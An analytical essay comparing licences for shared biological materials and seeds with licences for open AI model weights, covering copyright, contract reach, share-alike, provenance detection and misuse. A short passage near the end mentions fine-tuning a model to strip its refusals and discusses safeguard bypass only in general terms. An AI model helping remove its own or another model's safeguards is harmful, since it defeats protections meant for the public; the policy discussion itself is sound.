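A laboratory with no patent or copyright still controls its physical samples, and can refuse to send one until the recipient signs a contract. Kahl, Molloy and colleagues (2018), in *Opening options for material transfer*, explain that the OpenMTA is such a contract, in which the provider hands over material in exchange for a promise to follow the terms. That exchange is enough to make the contract valid without any intellectual property.

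The BPA removes the threat of a patent suit but does not supply any DNA, as the OpenMTA does. The BioBricks Foundation's *OpenMTA FAQs for Institutions* confirms that the OpenMTA includes no promise not to enforce patents, so a company that receives a patented sample under it may still need a patent licence before selling anything. OpenPlant's *OpenMTA Report*, which records a meeting of 23 researchers, lawyers and other experts in Cambridge in July 2015, describes the OpenMTA as a complement to the BPA.

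Its drafters started from the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA), which US universities have used since the 1990s, and removed any terms that hindered open sharing. The table compares the BioBricks Foundation's *The Open Material Transfer Agreement* with the UBMTA, as set out in *The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995) from AUTM, the association of US university technology managers.

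| Term | UBMTA (1995) | OpenMTA (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Teaching and academic research | Any lawful purpose, including commercial ones |
| Passing on the sample | Recipient refers outside requests to the provider, and needs written consent to share even within the institution | No consent needed, though the provider can ask for notice |
| Passing on modified versions | To non-profits for research and teaching, under similar terms; commercial transfer needs consent | No consent needed |
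| Ownership of the material | Provider keeps it, even inside the recipient's modified versions | No clause on the subject |
| Ending the agreement | Either side can give 30 days' notice, after which the recipient stops work and returns or destroys the material if asked | No termination clause |

The UBMTA's limits can bind people who never meant to accept them. Many universities let researchers exchange samples without paperwork, but their policies typically treat such exchanges as made under the UBMTA. Kahl and colleagues give the example of iGEM, a genetic engineering competition in which about 6,000 students a year share materials freely. Students who then want to found a company cannot directly use the materials they developed. The OpenMTA avoids this problem, and the repository Addgene now offers it as an option for samples that depositors are willing to send to companies (*What is the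 OpenMTA?*).

Controlling a sample gives a provider much less power over its use once the sequence is public. Kahl and colleagues point out that well-funded companies already got round the non-commercial terms on Addgene's samples by reading the sequences on its website and ordering the DNA from a synthesis company, which costs about $100 for a typical part. The provider owns the molecules in its tube but has no claim on identical ones made by someone else. The OpenMTA's drafters accepted the limits of their position, leaving out share-alike and not recommending the agreement for scarce materials or those under strict biosecurity rules.

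A model's weights file is equivalent to both an organism's physical sample and its genetic sequence. A developer can require the first recipient to accept its terms before sending the file, but that recipient then has everything needed to make perfect copies for everyone else.

### Whether copyright covers model weights

The developer would not need to worry about those copies if it owned a copyright in the weights. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that it probably does not own one.

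Henderson and Lemley's first argument concerns authorship. US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office refuses to register pictures that a user made just by prompting an AI model, because it regards the prompt as similar to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model is at least as remote from authorship. The developer's staff choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets each of the model's billions of numbers. A federal appeals court reaffirmed the human author requirement in March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, though that case was about a picture.

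Their second argument is that weights are functional. The copyright statute excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output. The Copyright Office rejected the DNA sequence for a similar reason.

Henderson and Lemley also consider four ways in which a developer might answer.

- **Compiled programs.** Copyright covers a program even in its compiled form, a string of ones and zeros that people cannot read, and users copy weights just as completely as they would copy a program. But a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas weights do not translate anything a person wrote.
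- **Training data.** Copyright can protect a creative selection of material, so a developer might argue that the weights embody its selection. Collecting most of the public internet with automatic filters is hardly a creative selection, however, and the finished model does not resemble the collection.
- **Memorised text.** A developer could train a model to memorise something the developer had written, then claim copyright in the stored copy. This would be awkward for companies that are telling other courts that their models do not store the books and articles they learned from.
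- **Accompanying software.** The code that ships with a model may well have copyright. But it is simple, and users can run the weights with other software.

The reply about training data is weakest for a small model trained on hand-picked material, because human choices account for more of the result. A Chinese case involved such a model. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model to turn selfies into cartoon characters, using drawings it had commissioned from artists. It sued the maker of a rival app, B612, whose model had a nearly identical structure and parameters. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court ruled on 31 March 2025 that copyright law did not protect Douyin's model, but unfair competition law did.

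British law may be more favourable to developers. Since 1988 it has given copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who made the arrangements for creating them, presumably the developer in this case. It is uncertain whether weights count as such a work, and in December 2024 the government consulted on abolishing the rule.

Courts have also ruled on whether weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this infringed copyright. The same month, the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the two rulings as contradictory on the status of weights. The Munich ruling does not help a developer enforce a licence, because the copyright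 in the lyrics belongs to the songwriters. It may hurt users, who could infringe somebody else's rights even with a valid licence from the developer.

Most people who have looked closely at whether copyright covers model weights agree with Henderson and Lemley. Beldiman seriously doubts that copyright covers trained models, and therefore that open source licences for them are valid. Michael Dolan, who oversees legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data at that point". No US court appears to have decided the matter, and the uncertainty gives developers some power. In March 2023 Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading its leaked LLaMA weights, and GitHub removed the program without a court ruling on whether Meta owned a copyright.

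### Other rights a developer might use

A patent covers an invention, such as a new training method, rather than a particular set of weights. It also takes years to obtain, and by then several newer models will have replaced the one it was meant to protect. Like the BioBricks Foundation, a developer would have to pay for a new application with each release.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. It suits closed models, because a company can sue an employee who takes the weights without permission. It cannot protect open weights, since publishing them makes them no longer secret.

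The European Union, unlike the United States, has a separate right in databases. It lasts 15 years and protects companies that have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually. A model fits this definition badly because a single weight means nothing without the others. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so Mistral might qualify but Moonshot would not.

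Unfair competition law worked for Douyin because the court was protecting Douyin's investment, whether or not B612's owner had accepted any terms. That makes this law more powerful than a contract. But the Beijing case involved a business rival that had used a model without permission. The ruling is much less useful to a developer that has invited the public to download its model, and probably no use against a criminal who does not compete with the developer.

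Henderson and Lemley also rule out two American statutes that companies might try to use, one against breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works and one against unauthorised access to computers. Someone who downloads published weights does neither. The Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not count as breaking a lock.

That leaves contract, which works only under certain conditions. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but are much less willing to enforce terms that just appear on a website. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence, but people regularly upload copies of models elsewhere with the licence altered or missing.

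Even clear acceptance may not make a licence enforceable, because contracts come under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Courts disagree about when the two conflict. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone directory database, even though copyright did not cover the listings. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge refused to let the social network X use its terms against a company that collected public posts, reasoning that X was trying to set up a private copyright system over material it did not own. Henderson and Lemley expect this reasoning to threaten clauses against training rival models the most. Clauses against harmful use are more likely to be enforced, because they protect public safety more than control over copying.

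### Who has to obey the terms

Suppose Alice accepts a developer's terms and downloads a model. Bob copies the files from Alice. Carol downloads them from an unofficial mirror site that doesn't require users to agree to any terms.

If copyright covered the weights, all three would need the developer's permission to make a copy. Bob and Carol have never dealt with the developer, but they would have to follow the licence or risk a lawsuit. Open source software works this way, which is why a phone maker has to comply with the Linux licence wherever it got the code.

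Without copyright, the contract binds only Alice, because only she agreed to it. The developer could sue Bob for persuading Alice to breach her contract, but an open licence allows her to share the model, so she has probably not breached anything. At most she may have failed to pass on a copy of the licence, and suing her for that would not stop Bob or Carol from using the model.

The same three people would be in different positions if they wanted a genetic part. Carol would have no mirror site, but she could read the sequence in a database and order the DNA.

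| Legal basis | Alice, who accepted | Bob, who copied from Alice | Carol, who used a public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software under copyright | Must follow the licence | Must follow the licence | Must follow the licence |
| Patented part under the BPA | Owes the user's duties and is safe from the contributor's patents | Owes no duties, but the contributor can sue unless Bob is Alice's customer or works for her | Owes no duties, but the contributor can sue |
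| Unpatented part under the BPA | Owes the user's duties | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Sample under the UBMTA | Breaks the agreement by sharing | Made no promise, but has the provider's property, and the provider could probably demand it back | Owes nothing |
| Sample under the OpenMTA | Owes credit or notice if the provider asked for it | Owes the provider nothing | Owes nothing |
| Weights without copyright | Must keep the promises she made | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

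Bob and Carol have a reason to accept the BPA when a patent applies, since signing it removes the threat of a lawsuit, but they have no such reason when weights are unprotected. The UBMTA is unusual because its power to bind Bob comes from ordinary ownership of a physical object. There is no similar basis for binding him when Alice gives him a copy of a computer file and keeps her own.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that the usual mechanism of an open source licence "likely won't work here". The developer could withdraw its permission, but Bob and Carol do not need it. AI companies also seem wary of testing their terms of use in court. When the article appeared in 2025, Henderson and Lemley could find no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms, though some had suspended users' accounts. This may be partly because many AI companies collect training data from websites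 whose terms forbid it, and would not want a court to decide that such terms are binding.

### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that supports open source projects, has written a licence called OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) that works whether or not anyone owns the weights. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped develop it, according to the foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025).

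The main clause lets recipients "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in the materials, which can include weights, code, data and documentation. The licence does not specify which rights apply to which component. It does not need to, because if a court in London found copyright in the weights and a court in New York did not, users in both places would still have permission. MIT and Apache 2.0 are less explicit because they were written for software.

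OpenMDW imposes few conditions. Anyone who passes the materials on must include the licence and any notices of origin. A recipient who sues anyone alleging that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. Users may do as they like with the model's outputs. They are responsible for clearing any third-party rights in the model, so the licence would not protect them from songwriters who had won a ruling like the one in Munich.

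These few conditions depend on the rights that the licence avoids specifying. A recipient accepts OpenMDW "by exercising rights granted", and someone who uses material that nobody owns is arguably not exercising any granted right. The licence also withdraws rights from a recipient who sues, but this is no deterrent if the recipient never needed them. It is some deterrent where the package includes copyrighted code or the developer has a relevant patent.

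OpenMDW's lawsuit clause has drawn criticism. The similar clause in Apache 2.0 applies only to patent claims. Richard Fontana of Red Hat told TechTarget that some programmers may think including copyright claims goes too far, because they suspect that AI companies trained models on their code without respecting its licence. A programmer who sued over such training would lose the right to use the model. Fontana sees no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over Apache 2.0.

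Several developers have chosen it nonetheless. In August 2026, Dolan asked the OSI to approve version 1.1, and *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) lists 19 Nvidia models and six from the US company Arcee AI that already used it. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had released a series of translation models under version 1.0. Amazon helped to develop OpenMDW but released Ergo under its own terms, which include a revenue clause. OpenMDW does not suit a company that wants large hosting firms to pay, because it grants all the rights for free.

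### Permission without property

Open terms grant permission and impose conditions, but without a property right only the permission is reliable. If a developer promises not to sue over its model, a hospital or a bank can use it without first working out whether the developer owned anything. The BPA offers the same assurance for unpatented parts. The developer gives up little by making this promise, and if it addresses the promise to everyone, as OpenMDW does, Bob and Carol are protected as well as Alice. The BPA protects only people who sign it and those who deal with them.

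Duties to give credit, pay a share of revenue, publish improvements or avoid certain uses are much weaker, because they apply only to people who have accepted them. The drafters of the BPA and the OpenMTA knew that they had little to withhold, so they asked for little, whereas AI companies have written longer and more restrictive licences for material they may not own.

Those licences still have some effect on large companies. A cloud provider that sells access to Kimi K3 can be identified, has money and a legal department, and probably wants to stay on good terms with Moonshot for the sake of the next model. It may well sign a separate agreement even if a court would not have forced it to. None of this applies to someone who downloads a model anonymously from a mirror site to commit a crime. The conditions therefore have the least effect on the people most likely to cause deliberate harm.

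Legislators could close the gap by creating a new right, as Congress did for computer chips in 1984. After the Copyright Office refused to register a chip that Intel had submitted, Intel sued, and Congress settled the issue by giving chip designs their own form of protection. A similar right in weights would let developers enforce conditions against Bob and Carol. It would also strengthen the kind of private control over a basic technology that Pollan objected to in crops, because owners could use the right against competitors and critics as easily as against criminals.

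California has taken a smaller step with its AI Transparency Act, scheduled to take effect in August 2026. The Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to include a licence term that obliges licensees to preserve the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. Providers must revoke the licence of anyone who removes that ability. The law makes this licence term mandatory, but the duty to preserve labelling still falls on licensees, and Carol has no licence to revoke. Henderson and Lemley would prefer a law that bans harmful uses of AI directly. It would apply to Alice, Bob and Carol alike, whether or not anyone owned the weights.

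## Duties to share improvements and record where copies go

Share-alike is the duty to pass on improvements under the same open terms. It is the most ambitious condition an open licence can impose, because it applies to future work. Since 2005 biologists and plant breeders have tried to create this duty through a patent licence, a public pledge and a chain of contracts. They have also asked users to record where material came from and who received it.

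The biological case for share-alike begins with a research tool that was given away and ended up helping Monsanto. In the 1980s the molecular biologist Richard Jefferson developed GUS, a gene that can turn plant cells blue. Researchers insert it along with the gene they are studying, and the colour shows which cells have taken up the inserted DNA. Jefferson recalls in *Science as Social Enterprise* that he sent samples and a manual to laboratories in dozens of countries with no licence, only a letter saying that he had applied for a patent and wanted everyone to use the method. One kit went to Agracetus, a Wisconsin company working for Monsanto. Its scientists could not tell whether their genes were reaching the right soybean cells. GUS solved the problem, and Monsanto later used it to develop Roundup Ready soybeans.

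Jefferson had hoped that companies and cooperatives everywhere would use GUS to solve local problems. In an interview for The Scholarly Kitchen's *Kitchen Essentials* (2024), he says it had the opposite effect. The large firms already had the seed lines, patents, regulatory experience and distribution, and he had given them what they lacked, "the ability to genetically engineer a soybean."

### The BiOS licences

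Jefferson's non-profit institute, Cambia, launched the BiOS licences in 2005 to attach conditions to the next technologies it gave away. It first needed a method of its own. Plant engineers relied heavily on *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that naturally inserts some of its DNA into plants, and more than a thousand patents covered ways of using it. Those patents defined the method by that one bacterium, so Cambia's scientists gave the same ability to three kinds of harmless bacteria, called the result TransBacter and patented it. They needed the patent to withhold the method from people who ignored their terms.

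The patent licence was free and allowed commercial use. In return, each licensee accepted three conditions:

- It would share with all other licensees any improvement to the method that it sought to patent.
- It would not use its own patents to stop other licensees from using the method.
- It would publish whatever it learned about the method's biosafety.

A seed company could therefore use TransBacter to engineer drought-tolerant maize, patent the maize and sell it on its own terms. But if the company patented a better version of TransBacter, every other licensee could use that version too.

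Janet Hope, a lawyer at the Australian National University, doubted that the BiOS licence was open source. Her clause-by-clause analysis, *Biological Open Source* (2006), compares the arrangement to a club. A programmer who releases an improvement to share-alike software gives rights directly to everyone who receives it. A BiOS licensee instead gave the rights to Cambia, which passed them on only to other licensees. Newcomers had to sign with Cambia, which could refuse them. Licensees who wanted the physical materials paid an annual fee for at least three years and had to route their technical discussions through Cambia. BiOS licensees also lacked the freedom programmers have to take the code and start a rival version if they fall out with a project's leaders.

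Many organisations joined anyway. Bundschuh's German article *Lernprozess oder Misserfolg?* ("Learning process or failure?", December 2012) reports about 50 licensees in autumn 2006 and more than 150 by 2008, including the chemical company BASF. Few of them seem to have collaborated much. BioForge, the website where Cambia hoped scientists would improve the tools together, attracted 2,500 registered users, but Jefferson told Bundschuh that nobody had really done anything. According to Louwaars's *Open Source Seed, a Revolution in Breeding* (2019), BiOS also did not much reduce the use of commercial licences for *Agrobacterium*.

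Jefferson at first blamed the way biologists work. A programmer can test a change almost instantly, while an experiment on plants takes months or years, and universities reward scientists more for discoveries than for improving a shared tool. By 2012 he had also turned against the licence. He told Bundschuh that a patent only gives its owner the right to go to court, so even a generous licence works by offering to remove the threat of a lawsuit. He decided to give up Cambia's patents and put its methods in the public domain, which also ended the duty to share improvements. He said BiOS had succeeded in one respect, by showing him what did not work.

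This experience is weaker evidence against share-alike than it looks. Jefferson had written that gene-transfer tools had little market pull at the time, so there may have been few improvements to share under any licence. By contrast, many people want to modify AI models, and fine-tuning is quick. The part of the BiOS story that applies most directly to AI is the scheme's dependence on one institute, Cambia. It ended when Cambia's founder changed his mind.

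### OSSI's abandoned licence

The breeders who founded the Open Source Seed Initiative (OSSI) wanted share-alike terms without patents. One of them, Frank Morton, had for years released his vegetable varieties for anyone to use, but worried that "some bad actor could patent it out from under me". *Beating the bounds* (Montenegro de Wit, 2017) describes two contracts drafted by the group's volunteer lawyers, one that left the seed completely free to use and another that let breeders collect royalties.

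The contracts ran to eight pages, too long to print on a seed packet of about three inches by four. Farmers and small seed companies also disliked how closely they resembled Monsanto's contracts. Breeders disagreed about royalties, because many public breeding programmes need the income. The Organic Seed Alliance, an advocacy group that had hoped to earn royalties, withdrew its support, and the core committee shrank to five or six people.

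OSSI gave up on the licence in February 2014, after nearly two years of work. In *The unexpected outcome of the Open Source Seed Initiative's licensing debate*, Kloppenburg (2014) explains that the group could write a legally defensible licence, but only one so complex that people were unlikely to pass it on with the seed. Allied organisations, mostly in poorer countries, also objected in principle to using the legal tools of the companies they opposed.

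The current version of the pledge that replaced the licence is 48 words long. Users may do anything they like with the seed. In return, they promise not to restrict anyone else's use of it or its derivatives, and to include the pledge whenever they pass either on. The Open Source Seed Initiative (OSSI) explains in its FAQ that breeders can keep a new variety developed from pledged seed private, but the pledge applies once they distribute it. They can arrange for a seed company to pay them a share of sales, provided that the arrangement binds nobody else. OSSI also accepts hybrids whose parent lines are unavailable, as long as the breeder names the parents. Such a hybrid is rather like an open-weight model released without its training data.

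OSSI has changed its view of the pledge's legal force. In 2014 Kloppenburg called the pledge "likely not legally binding". OSSI now says in its FAQ that it believes the pledge is enforceable, but gives no legal argument. Ajates et al. (2025), nine researchers and organisers in the open seed movement, including Kloppenburg, write that a pledge is not legally enforceable. No court appears to have settled the question.

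The pledge may still deter some companies. Ajates et al. argue that a company's intellectual property office will usually avoid seed whose ownership is unclear. This is plausible for a large firm that wants to patent its next variety, because it needs an undisputed claim. The pledge would not deter anyone who has no interest in owning the result.

### The German chain of contracts

AGRECOL, the German association behind the Open Source Seed Licence, considered a pledge but chose a contract so that it could take violators to court. Kotschi and Horneburg (2018) report in *The Open Source Seed Licence* that the first licensed varieties, a tomato and a wheat, came out in April 2017. Seven varieties had the licence by the time they wrote.

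1. A breeder registers a variety that nobody has distributed before. AGRECOL's project OpenSourceSeeds publishes a detailed description and stores a sample. Patent offices check whether an invention is new, so the published description is useful evidence if someone tries to patent the variety.
2. The seller prints a short version of the licence on each packet. Under OpenSourceSeeds' *Abridged version*, a customer accepts the terms by acquiring or opening the packet. For seed sold from open containers, OpenSourceSeeds' *General questions* tells sellers to get a signature.
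3. The customer can grow the seed, sell it and breed from it, but cannot claim a patent or plant variety rights over it or anything bred from it.
4. A customer who passes on the seed or a derivative has to use the same licence, and so becomes the licensor in a new contract. A clause in every contract lets AGRECOL pursue breaches at any point in the chain, even though it took no part in the sale.

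The last clause is a clever way to settle who will enforce the licence, but it does not help when somebody passes seed on without the contract. Ajates et al. acknowledge that recipients must be able to read and accept the terms at every transfer, and that seed very easily changes hands without any agreement. If a farmer gives a neighbour an unmarked bag, the neighbour has not agreed to the terms. Louwaars cites a legal analysis that found many uncertainties about enforcing contracts printed on seed bags in Germany.

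AGRECOL also has to detect breaches. It relies mainly on the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement on access to genetic resources. EU rules under the protocol require breeders to record when and where they obtained their material and what obligations came with it. Kotschi and Horneburg consider this a strong means of enforcing the licence. Louwaars replies that the records are not public. AGRECOL would therefore need grounds to suspect a particular variety, and then a way to make the breeder disclose its records. A DNA comparison could provide those grounds, though its reliability depends on the crop and the breeding method. OpenSourceSeeds warns that the licence may have less force in the United States, which has not ratified the protocol's parent convention.

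### Whether share-alike shuts breeders out

Louwaars's main objection is that share-alike can reduce access to breeding material. He directs Plantum, the Dutch association of seed companies, and acknowledges that some readers may suspect his employer's influence. Under European plant breeders' rights, a company can stop others from selling its variety but not from breeding with it. This breeder's exemption lets a rival cross the variety with its own and protect the result. A company that breeds with open source seed cannot protect the result, so companies that depend on selling protected varieties cannot use the seed. Louwaars thinks the breeder's exemption already keeps breeding material open enough. He adds that breeders who do not apply for patents or breeders' rights do not exclude anyone.

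He also worries about funding, because share-alike seed licences let anyone multiply and sell a variety, so a copier can undercut the breeder who spent years developing it. He estimates that European companies invest about 15% of seed sales in breeding. Dutch vegetable breeders alone spend at least €300 million a year. He doubts that donations and public funds could replace this investment.

The open seed movement answers that the exemption is shrinking, as OpenSourceSeeds (2018) argues in a newsletter. Louwaars agrees that patents on plant traits are part of the problem, because patent law traditionally has no such exemption. Ajates et al. add that anyone may use open source seed for any purpose, and that the licence only prevents people from taking it away from others. A company can do this with an unprotected variety by breeding from it and patenting the offspring.

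Both sides are right that share-alike excludes companies that need exclusive rights to recover their costs, and its supporters intend this. Whether the exclusion is worthwhile depends on how much of the useful work those companies do. Small breeders can do much of the work on ordinary vegetables, but genetic engineering requires more investment. OpenSourceSeeds permits it under its licence but expects that nobody will invest that much in a variety without exclusive rights. A share-alike licence on model weights would probably also discourage companies from spending heavily on improvements they would have to give away, but matter little to someone with a cheap modification and no product to sell.

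### Tags, notices and Addgene's records

Records can show where a sample came from or who has copies of it. The BioBrick Public Agreement (BPA) helps with the first by telling users to leave any identification tag in place. If the tag is marker DNA, a laboratory can read it by sequencing the part. The tag does not show where other copies have gone, and someone who orders the part from a synthesis company can leave the tag out.

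The OpenMTA lets a provider ask to be told when a recipient passes a sample on. Reporting is optional because the drafters wanted samples to move freely, and requiring a report at every transfer would add to the paperwork that scientists already avoid.

Addgene keeps much fuller records. *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials* (Nielsen, Bubela and colleagues, 2018) describes its system. The depositing scientist's university signs one agreement authorising Addgene to distribute a sample. Each institution that requests the sample then signs a standard transfer agreement, usually online, and the process takes two days on average. Addgene records every transaction and shows the depositor and the university where their materials have gone. By 2018 it had handled more than 200,000 transfer agreements and was sending out over 600 items a day to scientists in more than 95 countries.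 The paper's 13 authors include people from Addgene and the BioBricks Foundation, so they know the system well but are not neutral about it.

Addgene's success depends on being a single gatekeeper. Its terms are fixed, and an institution that wants a sample has to accept them. Universities dealing directly with one another tend to rewrite standard agreements, then spend weeks checking each other's changes. A central repository also keeps records of all its transfers in one place. But it can only record what passes through it, and some owners of commercially valuable gene-editing materials do not deposit them.

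The type of agreement also affects how fully the records show who has a sample. Most samples in 2018 went out under the older UBMTA, which tells recipients to refer outside requests to the provider. If they comply, every new user appears in the records. The OpenMTA lets recipients share samples themselves, so the records may show only the first person to receive each one.

People can keep good records of where material goes without anyone checking how it is used. Nielsen and colleagues think that institutions are unlikely to monitor many transfer agreements and that the chance of a lawsuit is remote. They conclude that the agreements should mostly just document a sample's origin and path.

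Hugging Face is the nearest equivalent to Addgene for model weights. It can require users to log in, give their details and accept a licence before they download a model. It also displays family trees of models, but relies on uploaders to declare which model they started from. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no need to return and can post a perfect copy elsewhere, whereas a biologist who wants more of a sample may find it easier to go back to Addgene than to ask a colleague.

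### What counts as a derivative of a model

A share-alike licence for model weights would have to define what counts as a derivative. Plant breeders have a fairly clear test, which is whether a new variety descends from the licensed seed. But developers can build on a model in several ways, some of which leave none of the original weights in the result.

| Method | What the new developer has | How someone might prove descent |
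|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A complete set of slightly changed weights | Compare the two sets of weights |
| Adapter | A small file of changes to apply to the original weights | Test which base model the file works with |
| Merging | Weights combined from two or more models | Compare the weights with each suspected parent |
| Training on outputs (distillation) | New weights that imitate the original's answers | Look for its habits or a hidden watermark in the answers |

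Nearly everyone would call a fully fine-tuned model a derivative of the original. An adapter's status is less clear, because the file is useless without the original model but contains none of it. If two models are merged, and one's licence requires derivatives to be shared under the same terms with no further restrictions while the other's forbids certain uses, nobody can release the merged model without breaking one of the licences.

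Developers disagree most about distillation. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models treated a new model as a derivative if it was trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. A plant breeder would find Google's terms odd, because they are roughly like claiming rights over a tomato bred from unrelated plants to taste the same as the breeder's own.

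A share-alike licence must also specify when the duty to share applies. If it applies only when someone passes on a copy, as with the Linux licence, a company that fine-tunes a model and sells access through its own servers doesn't have to share its improvements. Some software licences cover online services as well, and a share-alike licence for models would have to do the same to reach most commercial use.

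### How well outsiders can detect descent

Someone who has both sets of weights can detect fine-tuning reliably. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have differently arranged weights, while fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University used this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They measured how well the internal units of two models matched, then shuffled the units of one model and measured again. If the original order matched much better than the shuffled ones, the models were related. The tests identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models.

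The task is harder when the suspected copy runs on a private server. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena, proposes a method that compares only the models' answers. If a model agrees with the suspected parent much more often than unrelated models do, it is probably a descendant. In trials on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches the method reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real descendants. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the current leading models.

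Distillation is even harder to prove, because the new model shares no weights with the old one. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in a model's word choices, can carry over into models trained on its text. They could detect it even when only 5% of the training text had the watermark. This helps a company that runs its own closed model, but it is much less useful for open weights, because software usually adds the watermark as the model generates text, and anyone who runs the model can leave that step out.

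Statistical evidence does not always settle a dispute about copying. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis claiming that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model was too similar to that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 for the models to be independent. Huawei denied building its model on another company's. A seed company accused on the basis of a DNA comparison could face a demand for its breeding records, but the law did not require Huawei to keep comparable records.

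### How developers treat the duties they already have

People largely fail to meet even the lightest licence duties. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a February 2026 audit by James Jewitt and colleagues, checked whether people kept the licence text and copyright notice that permissive licences require. It traced about 124,000 chains from datasets to models to applications, covering 6,664 models. Around 96% of the models lacked the required licence text, and only about 3% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications built on models that had both, fewer than 6% preserved the notices properly.

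Much of this is probably carelessness. Hugging Face lets an uploader select "MIT" from a list, and many people may think that is all they need to do. Other changes are harder to excuse. In 2025, Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site and found that licences tended to drift from restrictive to more open terms from one generation of models to the next, often in violation of the original licence. A share-alike clause that few people copied would fail in the way OSSI predicted its eight-page contract would.

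Two disputes in March 2026 involved companies that had the means to comply. In one, the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user noticed a name containing "kimi" in the data that Cursor's service returned. The Kimi licence required products earning more than $20 million a month to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently, and Cursor's reported revenue was well above that. A Cursor executive replied that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the Kimi base. Moonshot then said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company, and a Cursor co-founder said that leaving out the credit was a mistake.

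The other dispute concerned Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, which presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as a major domestic model. Users found the architecture of DeepSeek V3 named in the model's configuration file. Rakuten had not mentioned DeepSeek in its announcement, and it added DeepSeek's licence notice to the release only after complaints.

Public embarrassment worked quickly in both cases, without court action. But users identified the models' origins from labels the companies had left in place, and anyone trying to hide where a model came from would remove those labels. Both companies also had reputations and business relationships to protect. Attribution duties can therefore influence established firms, much as OSSI's pledge may influence a seed company's lawyers.

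### Whether share-alike would reduce misuse

Share-alike was designed to stop people from restricting access to improvements, and it treats useful and dangerous improvements alike. If someone fine-tuned a model released under a share-alike licence to remove its refusals, publishing the altered model for everyone to download would satisfy the licence. A criminal who made the same change and kept the result private would also comply, because the duty to share applies only when someone passes on a copy.

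Share-alike would often constrain people who are being cautious. A research group might fine-tune a model to study how well it could help with a cyberattack, then want ten trusted laboratories to check the findings. Under share-alike, the group could not forbid those laboratories from passing the weights on, so it would have to keep the model to itself or risk its spread. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records might also hesitate to share it with a partner, because the partner could publish the weights and models can memorise parts of their training data.

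Share-alike has some value for defence. If a company releases a model that it has made better at finding software flaws, other companies can use that model to repair their own systems. Researchers can also inspect published derivatives for hidden problems. These benefits depend on defenders acting faster than attackers, who receive the same weights at the same time.

The third BiOS condition, which required licensees to publish biosafety information, suits AI better than the duty to share improvements. A similar clause could require companies that fine-tune a model to report dangerous abilities or safeguard failures, without making them release the new weights. Instead of being published immediately, these reports should go first to the original developer and others who can fix the problem, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would show readers how to do it. Records like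 Addgene's would help, since a developer that knows which companies run its model can warn them. Many companies would have reason to cooperate, as they would want the warnings themselves.

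## What a misuser gains from a genetic part and from model weights

A licence cannot bind a criminal, but this matters little if the licensed material is of no use for crime, as is true of most genetic parts that biologists share. Kahl and colleagues expected the OpenMTA to suit bacterial strains, plasmids (the small rings of DNA that carry most parts) and other basic samples that laboratories can easily copy or get elsewhere. Green fluorescent protein, which makes cells glow, is a typical shared part.

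Biologists can share a fluorescent protein while restricting access to a dangerous virus because the two are separate objects. An AI developer cannot separate a finished model's useful abilities from its dangerous ones in the same way, so anyone who downloads the weights gets both.

### Six points of comparison

| | Common genetic part | Hazardous sequence | Weights of a leading open model |
|---|---|---|---|
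| Range of functions | One, such as making a cell glow | One, which could be very harmful | Thousands, from translation to finding flaws in software |
| Skill and equipment still needed | A basic laboratory and some training | A specialised laboratory and skills that few people have | A server for digital harm, and a laboratory as well for biological harm |
| Cost of copying | About $100 by synthesis, almost nothing in bacteria | Similar per letter, though many synthesis companies screen orders | The cost of a download |
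| Ease of modification | Weeks for each round of building and testing | Weeks or longer, with some danger to the person doing it | Hours or days of fine-tuning |
| Visibility of use | Orders and deliveries leave records | The same, with more people watching for it | None to the developer if users run the model privately |
| Speed of harm | Little harm to do | Slow to prepare, but may then spread by itself | Hours, for an attack on a computer network |

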